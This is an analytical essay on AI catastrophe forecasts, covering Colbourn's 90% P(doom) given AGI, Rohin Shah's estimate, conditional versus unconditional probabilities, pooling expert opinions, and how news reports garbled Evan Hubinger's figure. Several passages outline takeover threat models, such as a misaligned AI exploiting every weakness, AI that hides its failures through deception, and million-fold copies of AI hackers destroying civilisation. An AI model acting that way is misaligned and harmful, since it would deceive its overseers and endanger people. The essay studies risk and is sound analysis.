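In *P(doom|AGI) is high*, Greg Colbourn (2023) puts the probability of doom given AGI at about 90%. He wrote the essay because many people in effective altruism who take the risk seriously estimate the probability at 1–10%, and he couldn't see what they thought would happen in the other 90–99% of cases. He offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the probability is 10% or less, and entered the essay in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest.

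He names four unsolved problems:

- outer alignment, which means giving an AI the right objective;
- inner alignment, which means making sure that it actually adopts that objective;
- misuse by humans;
- coordination in a world with many powerful AIs.

An approach that works on one or two of these problems leaves the others unsolved. Colbourn argues that each solution also has to be watertight if the AI is much smarter than its makers, because the AI or a malicious user will find any gap. Like Soares, he sees survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right.

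If humanity faces four independent problems and has a 56% chance of solving each, its chance of solving all four is about 10% (0.56⁴). The chance of doom is then about 90% if any single failure is fatal, but about 63% if each failure has only a 50% chance of being fatal.

One commenter disputed the assumption that failing to solve any one of the four problems would lead to doom, arguing that Colbourn hadn't explained for any of them why catastrophe would still be likely if people had solved the other three. The commenter also thought it was unfair to demand a detailed technical argument for a low probability when nobody had one for a high probability either. Colbourn answered that none of the four problems was anywhere near being solved. That may be true, but it doesn't show that failing to solve only one of them would cause catastrophe.

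The same commenter cited Carlsmith and the many reviewers of his report who gave 10% or less. Colbourn rejected their estimates because they start by assuming that humanity is fine and then list what must go wrong. Neither the commenter nor Colbourn mentioned that the figures cover only catastrophes by 2070 and include the chance that nobody builds the dangerous systems. Excluding that chance changes Carlsmith's estimate only slightly, since his original numbers give only about 10% even if APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them.

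Another commenter doubted that Murphy's law, the rule that anything that can go wrong will, was a good way to estimate probabilities. The commenter argued that assuming the worst helps engineers find weaknesses, but that most things that can go wrong don't. Colbourn replied that the rule becomes more accurate as the AI gets smarter than the people trying to align it. The commenter agreed that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI would exploit every weakness, but said this didn't mean that every training method that could produce such an AI would produce one.

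Colbourn thought it nearly did follow, because AI starts out misaligned and only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned. He pointed out that a lottery ticket has only two outcomes but doesn't have a 50% chance of winning. The commenter answered that developers try to produce aligned goals instead of picking goals at random, and that an AI has to be aligned only by the time it could take power, since earlier systems are too weak to do much harm. Colbourn saw the failures of weak systems as evidence about stronger ones, and believed developers would have to succeed on the first attempt with an AI that could take power.

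The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how much developers can learn about aligning strong AI systems by practicing on weak ones. If they can learn a lot, it matters much less that only a narrow range of goals is safe, but if they learn little, their success with harmless systems gives little reassurance about strong ones.

A third objector thought that conquering the world was too hard, especially for an AI that its enemies could examine while it plotted. Colbourn replied that researchers can't yet interpret what they see inside these models, and that doom doesn't require an all-powerful AI. Colbourn argued that AI hackers of roughly human ability, copied a million times and running a million times faster, could destroy civilisation.

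He defines doom in several ways in the essay's notes and comments. He offers Ord's definition, the loss of most of humanity's potential, but says he mostly thinks of everyone being killed. For readers who doubt that AI will improve itself very suddenly, he suggests a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people and ends civilisation as we know it. In the comments, he also counts a future where a few highly productive people are copied many times and most humans don't exist. A 90% probability that any of these outcomes happens is easier to defend than a 90% probability of extinction alone.

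In one reply, Colbourn says he is "reasonably optimistic" that people can stop building AGI and so avoid doom. If that meant a 70% chance of stopping for good, his unconditional probability of doom would be 30% × 90% = 27%, assuming doom requires AGI. The 10% chance he gives of avoiding doom if AGI is built comes mostly from exotic possibilities, such as the world being a simulation, and almost none of it from researchers succeeding in the ordinary way.

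### What the condition leaves open

A conditional figure distinguishes two reasons for a low P(doom). One person may give catastrophe this century a 5% chance because she thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving and would certainly kill everyone. Another may be certain that it will arrive but think it has only a 5% chance of killing everyone. The first should care most about stopping anyone from building it, and the second about making it slightly safer.

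One person replying to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, thinks that much of the probability of survival in expert surveys comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman. Another expects some optimistic forecasts to include the chance that governments will ban or severely curb the technology. Such forecasts shouldn't be cited as evidence that regulation isn't needed, since the forecast risk may be low only because the forecaster expects regulation.

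A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about AI risk, says that many people massively underrate the danger because they believe superintelligence is impossible. Asking them for the probability of catastrophe conditional on superintelligence being built sets that belief aside. This doesn't work for someone who is certain it can't be built, since a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined, but few people should be that certain.

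An estimate that assumes AGI has been built can still depend on when the forecaster expects it to arrive. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI would be 40% likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrived before 2040 and 10% likely if it arrived later. Assuming AGI does arrive, one thinks there is an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2040, and the other thinks 20%. Their probabilities of catastrophe given AGI are 34% and 16%, and these differ only because the forecasters disagree about timing.

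Colbourn's case for a moratorium also assumes that the risk depends on when AGI is built. He thinks AGI might be two years away or less, and wants more time so that researchers can either solve alignment or prove it impossible. If more time could lead to a solution, his 90% estimate applies to AGI built soon, and the estimate for AGI built after a long moratorium should be lower. A condition with a date, such as "given AGI by 2070", is narrower but still groups AGI built in 2028 with AGI built in 2069.

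The condition also does not specify who builds AGI. A cautious international project and a company racing its rivals could build equally capable systems with very different risks, and a probability conditional on AGI averages over both cases. If governments are more likely to ban AGI when they cooperate well, then cooperation will more often be poor in the futures where AGI is built, which lowers the chance of handling it safely. The probability of catastrophe given AGI can therefore be higher than the risk if a careful group built it.

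This problem affects the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, much less because the claim covers every builder. Someone who puts the average risk at 95% can put it at 50% or less in at most one case in ten, so learning who had built the system could rarely change their estimate much.

Colbourn argues that if doom given AGI is at least 50% likely, as he estimates, the companies are in a "suicide race" and someone senior should quit publicly. But whether a company should stop depends on how much stopping would change the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company builds AGI. If it stops, there is an 80% chance that a more reckless rival will build it instead, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if the rival does. The risk is then 80% × 25% = 20%, the same as if the company had gone ahead. With these numbers, stopping would help only if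 it also made the rival more careful or less likely to build.

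## Estimates with and without further safety work

Estimates that assume AGI is built can still differ in how much safety work they assume people do beforehand. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, was unusually specific about this when AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019. He guessed that there was about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI even if people who focus on the long-term future did nothing more to prevent one. That leaves a risk of about 10%.

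### What Shah's 90% takes for granted

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interviewer asks how likely things are to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah later described the scenario he had in mind as one where the AI safety field vanishes but its existing work remains. The scenario also includes conscientious AI researchers who care about safety without any influence from effective altruism or the rationalist community around LessWrong. He thinks these researchers would notice failures and correct them.

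The 10% therefore still assumes some safety work, and Shah's optimism depends mostly on that work. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that systems fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones. He expects researchers to fix the cause of each failure, and companies to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. If a system went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, nobody would have time to do this, and he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more.

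Shah gives an example of researchers responding to a problem: the large amount of work on fairness that followed the discovery of biased AI systems. Bias is fairly easy to find once somebody looks for it, so the example is weaker evidence about a system that hides its failures. Shah responds that he would be very surprised if an AI deceived people fatally and nobody had caught an earlier system trying something similar.

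A reader of the interview doubted that companies and governments would be careful enough, since most of the harm from extinction would fall on other countries and future generations. Shah agreed that they would do much less than they should. But he thought an altruist would want the risk to be well below 1%, so companies and governments could fall far short of that standard and still leave the risk at 10%.

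Descriptions of Rohin Shah's 90% estimate differ in what they cover. In *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Asya Bergal, one of his interviewers, called it the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. AI Impacts' summary of the interview covers only human extinction caused by AI "adversarially optimizing against humans". When a reader pointed out the difference, Shah explained that he had considered only conflicts between what an AI is trying to do and what humans want. His estimate therefore leaves out people who misuse AI, and futures in which humans slowly hand over control without such a conflict. He accepted that his 10% would have to include permanent disasters short of extinction that came from such a conflict.

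He gave the 90% before taking other researchers' opinions into account, so it is an independent impression. He told the same reader that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%.

Shah's 10% happens to equal Ord's one in ten, but Ord's figure is unconditional and assumes more safety work will be done. To compare the two more fairly, Shah later supposed that work by longtermists would halve the risk to 5%, or very slightly more given AGI this century, against Ord's 20% given AGI this century. He thought a fourfold difference was small when both numbers were so uncertain.

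He also guessed what more effort would achieve, while warning that these numbers were even more made up than the first one.

| What longtermists do | Shah's rough risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 10% |
| What he expects them to do | 5% |
| Much more than he expects | 3–4% |
| Work that turns out to be very successful | 0.1% |

Unlike the other rows, the last one assumes a result instead of an amount of effort, so it doesn't show a funder what a larger budget would achieve. Shah soon raised his first figure by about five percentage points, to 15%, and his second by about four, to 9%, because he was pessimistic about futures in which AI abilities increase suddenly. With these figures, the work he expects removes two fifths of the risk instead of half.

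By 2026 Shah was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he still hadn't seen a compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default, and that he expected people to see many of the problems in advance. The 2019 question would be harder to ask him now. The research assumed to remain in place would include seven more years of work, and whoever asked would have to decide whether to exclude his own team, which belongs to a company but does the safety field's work.

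### Forecasts that name the safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) stated the conditions in their questions, whereas Shah had to explain afterwards which efforts he was leaving out. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if large language models (LLMs) had particular abilities, and if governments and companies had adopted particular safeguards.

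| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

AI companies keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The law also requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these two kinds of safeguards remove about 90% of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%, which lowers the estimate to 0.4%. The 0.4% can't be compared with the 1.5%, because the 1.5% is conditional on a different ability.

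None of these numbers is a probability of existential catastrophe. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, while the threshold for a catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament was one in ten. The numbers also cover a single year and include epidemics in which AI played no part.

The 1.25% is also not the risk without safeguards. The question about the AI ability alone doesn't specify the response, so an expert could allow for safeguards that might exist anyway. If an expert thought there was a 30% chance of such safeguards, the risk without them would be about 1.6%, because 30% × 0.4% + 70% × 1.6% ≈ 1.25%.

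One of the conditions soon came true. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had put the risk at 1.5% if this happened. A later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found a median of only 0.3%, even though it asked about a slightly wider event that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two groups differ, and some people in the later one may not have known about o3. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will adopt their conditional forecasts once the condition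 is met.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030, under two scenarios for how society responds. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, but only five stayed above 10% with pragmatic mitigations. Those five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

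MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the same study, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the $100 billion threshold, so the 10% covers much smaller harms than P(doom) does. The choice of scenario also matters when the numbers are reused. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reports the business-as-usual figures because few of the companies acknowledged the risks. But a company can take precautions without publicly acknowledging a risk, and its competitors or government may act even if the company doesn't.

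### Learning that little was done

Shah imagined the safety field vanishing for no particular reason. But if people had in fact done little safety work, they would probably have had a reason. If early systems had proved docile and easy to understand, for example, researchers might have moved on to other problems, and the lack of work would be a sign that the danger was small.

An invented example with 1,000 equally likely futures shows how much the two probabilities can differ. The danger is large in half of the futures and small in the other half, and people usually notice which kind of future they are in.

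| Future | Number | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large danger, much safety work | 450 | 135 | 30% |
| Large danger, little safety work | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Small danger, much safety work | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Small danger, little safety work | 400 | 16 | 4% |

Safety work halves the risk whether the danger is large or small. But catastrophe occurs in 46 of the 450 futures with little safety work (10%) and in 137 of the 550 with much safety work (25%), so comparing only those two percentages could lead someone to conclude that safety work is harmful.

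To estimate the effect of imposing a low level of safety work, we keep 500 futures of each kind and change only the amount of work. With little work in every future, there would be 500 × 60% + 500 × 4% = 320 catastrophes, or 32%. With much work in every future, there would be 160, or 16%. In causal notation, the 10% is P(C | L), where L stands for little work, and the 32% is P(C | do(L)), where "do" means that someone imposes L from outside. A funder deciding whether to pay for safety research needs the second kind of figure.

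The gap runs the other way if the reasons for the neglect, such as incompetent governments, are themselves signs of higher risk.

Parry and colleagues report a real case in which forecasters revised their risk estimates after learning the results of a trial. The nonprofit Active Site had run a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with access to LLMs, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% with LLMs and 12% with only the internet. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% because forecasters had learned something about how difficult the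 work already was, not because the trial had made an outbreak less likely.

A law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would change the risk. But forecasters who assume such a law can also take it as evidence of greater danger, because governments might pass it only after a frightening near miss. Any experts in Williams and colleagues' study who reasoned this way would have given a higher estimate than if they had considered only the effect of passing the law today. The safeguards may therefore help more than the 0.4% estimate implies.

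### A pause and a research programme

A pause in AI development and a programme of safety research can reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount but change different published estimates. The hypothetical forecaster whose beliefs give six values for P(doom) puts the chance of AGI at 60% by 2070 and 80% by 2100, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 20%. Suppose a pause would cut her estimates for AGI to 30% by 2070 and 70% by 2100, and a research programme would cut her estimate for catastrophe given AGI to 10%.

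| Policy | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 60% × 20% = 12% | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| Pause | 20% | 30% × 20% = 6% | 70% × 20% = 14% |
| Research | 10% | 60% × 10% = 6% | 80% × 10% = 8% |
| Both | 10% | 30% × 10% = 3% | 70% × 10% = 7% |

Either policy halves her unconditional figure for 2070, but the pause doesn't change her probability given AGI. Readers need both figures to see that the pause lowers the risk and to tell the two policies apart. By 2100 most of the benefit of the pause has gone, because it mainly delayed AGI. The benefits of the two policies also overlap, since research alone lowers the 2070 figure by six percentage points, but by only three if there is already a pause.

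A pause would probably affect the conditional figure too. If researchers used the extra time well and the chance of catastrophe given AGI fell to 15%, the pause alone would lower her unconditional figures to 4.5% for 2070 and 10.5% for 2100. But if AGI arrived by 2070 despite the pause, someone might have built it in secret and with less care. If that raised the chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 from 20% to 30%, her unconditional figure for 2070 would still fall from 12% to 30% × 30% = 9%.

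The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey of its panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. The difference isn't a reliable estimate of what a pause would achieve, because progress might be slow if the technology had proved harder than expected, which would be reassuring about the decades that followed. If governments stopped companies from building something they already knew how to build, the delay wouldn't provide that reassurance.

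### Forecasts that change the response

The Future Fund's prize raised a further difficulty because the fund's own spending might change the probability it was asking for. One reader of the announcement argued that the fund's existence already lowered the chance of catastrophe given AGI, that the prize lowered it further, and that a high answer would lower it again by attracting more money. A low answer would do the opposite. A forecaster who convinced the fund that the risk was high might therefore prompt spending that made the forecast too high.

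Another reader thought it would be easier to defend a high probability "as things stand", with alignment research and governance staying roughly where they were. Somebody asked whether that meant AGI arriving tomorrow, which didn't seem useful to predict. The reader conceded that the two would be equivalent if there were no progress at all. An estimate on this basis doesn't depend on who reads the forecast, but hardly anyone expects research and governance to stay where they are.

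A forecast that affects how much safety work people do can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for that reaction. Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody paid attention, and each percentage point in the published figure leads to enough extra work to cut the risk by half a point. If the forecaster publishes p, the risk becomes 30% − p/2. Publishing 30% would lower the risk to 15%, but publishing 20% would lower it to exactly 20%. For most forecasters the reaction is far weaker than this. If each point cut the risk by only a twentieth of a point, the accurate figure would be between 28% and 29%, and the adjustment would be small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

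If people react suddenly to a forecast, there may be no single number that stays correct once it is published. Suppose a funder will pay for a large safety programme only if the forecast is above 35%, and the risk is 40% without the programme and 25% with it. A forecast of 40% triggers the programme, which lowers the risk to 25%, while a forecast of 25% doesn't trigger it, so the risk stays at 40%. Any other number would also be wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers with the assumption behind each, which is also more useful to a funder who wants to know what the money would achieve.

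### Low forecasts that count on regulation

One of Hanania's readers warned that a low forecast may already factor in regulation, and there is some evidence that forecasters expect governments to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

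If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 5% chance overall, a 70% chance of effective regulation and a 2% chance of catastrophe with it, her figure without regulation must be 12%:

70% × 2% + 30% × 12% = 5%

Her 5% estimate depends on politicians regulating AI, so it doesn't support an argument against regulation.

The argument doesn't establish that any particular forecaster is counting on regulation, or that the risk without it is high. A forecaster's probability of catastrophe given no regulation can't exceed her overall probability divided by the probability she gives to no regulation. If she says 1% overall and thinks regulation is as likely as not, her probability without it is at most 2%. If she says 5% overall and gives regulation only a 10% chance, it is at most 5.6%. A low forecast is therefore better evidence that regulation isn't needed when the forecaster thinks regulation is unlikely.

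But that ceiling applies to learning that governments didn't regulate AI, whereas a politician is deciding whether to prevent them from regulating it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will prove dangerous in half of all futures, that governments will regulate in exactly those futures, and that regulation will cut the risk there from 40% to 2%, so her overall forecast is 1%. She would lower it to zero if she learned that governments had seen no need to regulate, but raise it to 20% if somebody made regulation impossible.

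## Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton has given two probabilities of AI catastrophe, one that takes other people's opinions into account and one that doesn't. Most forecasters publish only one figure, and readers have to guess which kind it is. Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and he has warned about AI since leaving Google in 2023.

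In a recorded question session at the AI-testing organisation METR in June 2024, Hinton said he thought the risk of "the existential threat" was above 50%. He added that he doesn't usually say so, because others think it is lower. He gave 10–20% as the figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

Hinton's first number is his independent impression, and the second is roughly his all-things-considered credence. He gave them together, so the difference isn't a change of mind. JLW Newsletter (2026) mistook it for one, describing a "shift from 50% to 15%" and inferring that Hinton thought the field was responding to warnings.

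It is less clear that Hinton fully believes the lower number. He might quote 10–20% because he has moved towards his colleagues' views or because he doesn't want to sound like an outlier, and his words at METR fit either explanation.

### The lower figure since 2024

Hinton used to avoid giving a number. In a 2023 interview transcribed in the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he joked that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was between 0 and 100%, then said only that it was "not inconceivable". By the end of that year he was saying 10%. When a BBC radio presenter asked him on 26 December 2024 whether anything had changed, he answered "not really, 10% to 20%", according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024). Another guest, the politician Sajid Javid, remarked that this was an increase. The press reported the new estimate as the chance of human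 extinction within three decades.

The event and time horizon in Hinton's estimates have varied since then. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a machine-generated summary of a 2025 interview, gives a 20% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within 20 years. In September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and said nobody knew how to make a sensible estimate.

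If Hinton's 2024 figure meant 15% spread evenly over thirty years, it would be about 5% a decade, so 10% in one decade is twice that rate. He may now expect the danger sooner. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said in the *Newsnight* interview that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. If the risk comes mainly from the arrival of superintelligence, an earlier arrival raises the ten-year figure a lot and the thirty-year figure much less.

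Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* reports that Hinton also expects to live to see superintelligence, citing his interview with the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse*. He is 78, so he presumably thinks superintelligence is very likely within thirty years, which would make his conditional and unconditional figures nearly equal.

His assumptions about the response are less clear. In the same interview he put humanity's chance of survival at 80–90%, which sounds like an overall forecast. But in Vienna in October 2026, according to news.at's German-language report *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he said the number also meant that "we will probably be fine if we do the right thing". If the 10–20% applied only to futures in which people do the right thing, his overall estimate of the risk would be higher.

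NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that Hinton told an interviewer in September that the 10–20% was more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes him telling *The Guardian* that the point of giving numbers "is to say this is a serious risk", because nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His range is therefore a poor basis for fine comparisons with other people's estimates.

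### Should he have moved?

The case for forecasters moving towards people who disagree with them is that those people have often seen the same evidence and reason about it equally well, so their disagreement is a sign that the forecaster may have made a mistake. Similarly, if two bookkeepers with equally good track records add up the same column and get different totals, neither has reason to trust her own total just because it is hers.

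There is also a mathematical reason to move toward the group's average. If one person gives catastrophe a 60% chance and three give it 5%, their average is about 19%. A forecast's score is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If there is no catastrophe, the averaged forecast scores 0.035, while the four people's scores average 0.092. If there is one, the averaged forecast scores 0.66 and the people's scores average 0.72. On this measure, a group's averaged forecast never scores worse than its members do on average, but it can easily score worse than the best-informed member.

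Hinton's colleagues disagree. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, as giving "around, like, 20 percent". The third winner, Yann LeCun, has played down the threat. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no.

The case against moving is that these people may not be his equals on this question. Some may have thought about it little, and AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought more about the risk gave higher estimates. Others have something to gain. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said there was a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, and Hinton discounts his view because Huang "wants to sell more chips". That seems a fair reason to give Huang less weight, but a consistent forecaster would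 also ask what people who have built careers on warning about AI stand to lose by changing their minds.

Dissenters may also not have formed their views independently. If three people say 5% because they all read it in the same survey, they should count as one opinion. And "everybody I know" is not a random sample of informed people.

A forecaster can test whether a disagreement deserves weight by asking for the reasons behind it. Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had succeeded. A forecaster in his position needn't move his estimate as far toward his critics' as one who can't answer their arguments.

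### Averaging four opinions

How far to move also depends on the method. To average the same four people by the geometric mean of odds, we turn 60% into odds of 1.5 to 1 and 5% into odds of 1 to 19:

(1.5 × 1/19 × 1/19 × 1/19)^(1/4) ≈ 0.12

Odds of 0.12 to 1 are a probability of 0.12 ÷ 1.12, or about 11%. The simple average was 19%.

The simple average can't fall below 15%, because the first person's 60% alone contributes 15 points. If the three peers said 0.1% instead of 5%, the simple average would still be about 15%, while the geometric mean of odds would be about 0.6%. The simple average makes sense if you think one of the four has the right probability and can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all four are reading the same evidence with some error. With the geometric mean, if all four learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too, so it doesn't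 matter whether they update before or after pooling.

This pooling method is sensitive to extreme answers. A single 0% has odds of zero and makes the whole pool 0%. Adding a fifth person at 99% raises the pool from 11% to 32%, but adding one at 99.999% raises it to 65%. Anyone who adjusts for other people's opinions therefore has to get those opinions right. In the METR session, Hinton put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects this and calls such certainty "insane".

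Nobody knows what method Hinton used, if any. But if his own number were 60% and he took everyone else's to be 5%, we could work out how much weight *w* he was giving himself:

odds = 1.5^w × (1/19)^(1 − w)

Hinton would need to give his own estimate a weight of about 22% to arrive at 10%, and about 47% to arrive at 20%. The lower figure could come from someone who counts himself as one voice in four or five, and the higher from someone who trusts his own judgment almost as much as everyone else's combined.

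### Counting the same opinion twice

Suppose the first of the four people reports his adjusted 11% in a survey, while the other three report their unadjusted 5%. The geometric mean of odds of the survey answers is about 6%, rather than 11%. This counts the three peers' views twice, once in their own answers and once in his, and reduces the weight of his original view from a quarter to one sixteenth.

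The error can also go in the other direction. If the three peers had all adjusted to 11% and Hinton had reported his raw 60%, the pooled estimate would be about 19%. Pooling a list that mixes raw and adjusted numbers can therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low, and correcting it requires knowing who adjusted and by how much. Published lists rarely include this information, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes only Hinton's figure above 50%.

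If everyone adjusts fully to the same group, the average is still right, but the disagreement disappears. Four people who all say 11% look as if they reached that number independently. A reader can't see that one of them finds the arguments far more worrying than the others do, so the reader has no reason to ask him why.

The problem gets worse when people adjust to opinions that others don't hold. Suppose four researchers all privately think 60%, but each believes the other three think 5%. Each publishes 11%. The published figures then seem to confirm each researcher's belief that the others are much less worried. There is a little evidence that something like this happens in AI companies. According to 凤凰网, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the media and express fear in private.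 This is one former employee's account, and it describes caution in public rather than deference to colleagues, but outsiders would see the same low numbers.

Averaging estimates also fails to combine evidence that people hold separately. Suppose two researchers both start at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Each then discovers a reason for concern that triples the odds, and the two reasons are unrelated. Both researchers now estimate 14% (3 to 19), so any average of their estimates is also 14%. Someone who knew both reasons would multiply the odds by nine and get 32%. To reach that figure, the researchers have to share their reasons as well as their numbers.

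On *Newsnight*, Hinton was asked about a figure from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and agreed that it was reasonable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had answered criticism of Hubinger by citing Hinton, among others, as having held a similar position for years. Listing "Hinton, 10% within ten years" beside Hubinger's figure therefore partly counts Hubinger's opinion twice.

### Which number to use

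For a personal decision, the all-things-considered figure is the right one to use, because other people's views are evidence too. Sometimes both figures lead to the same decision, since nobody would board Hinton's bus at 10% or at 50%. But someone deciding whether to save for retirement in thirty years might reasonably keep saving at 15% and save much less at 60%.

If their estimates will be pooled, people should report their independent impressions, ideally noting how much they know and where they got their view. The person pooling the estimates can then decide how much weight to give each one. An independent impression can still include a person's doubts about the structure of their own model.

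The independent impression is also the one to use for judging an argument. Suppose the first person's independent impression fell from 60% to 30% because a critic found a flaw in his reasoning. If he gives that impression a quarter of the weight, his adjusted figure would fall only from 11% to 8%, which makes a serious flaw look minor.

Shah estimated a 10% risk before allowing for other researchers' opinions. Hinton's estimate on the same basis is above 50%, while his 10–20% figure allows for those opinions. The comparison is inexact, because Shah considered a narrower danger and assumed that longtermists would do no more work on it. Even so, the two disagree about the arguments far more than you would think from comparing 10% with 10–20%.

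## How lists and news reports compare unlike figures

The figure that *Newsnight* put to Geoffrey Hinton came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Within days, news reports had changed the date, the size of the number, what it assumed and who had said it. Lists of P(doom) figures lose the same details, usually because they have room for only one number per person.

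### One post and its retellings

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the day before. Coxon gave no probability in his posts, but wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also quotes a third researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote that AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years, but gave no probability.

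Hubinger's figure is therefore the only probability. It is for the death of all humans by September 2036. He states no condition, so the figure should already allow for the chance that nobody builds a dangerous enough AI by then. He doesn't say whether it takes account of other people's opinions. In a follow-up post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he said that present models pose little risk and that he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

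Some outlets reported all this correctly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* both give the probability as "more than 10%" and the period as ten years, attribute the estimate to Hubinger, and report Coxon's words separately. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the figure is Hubinger's, not Anthropic's.

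The most common mistake was getting the date wrong. The newsletter article *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly, but a few sentences later restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The error probably arose because Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade", though Coxon's decade ends around 2030 and Hubinger's ends in 2036.

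Only about four of Hubinger's ten years come before the end of 2030, so if his 10% were spread evenly, about 4% would fall by then. The difference could be larger if the danger comes with superintelligence. Someone who gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2036, and thought it 20% likely to kill everyone soon after it arrived, would put extinction at 2% by 2030 and 10% by 2036. The newsletter's 10% by 2030 would then be five times too high.

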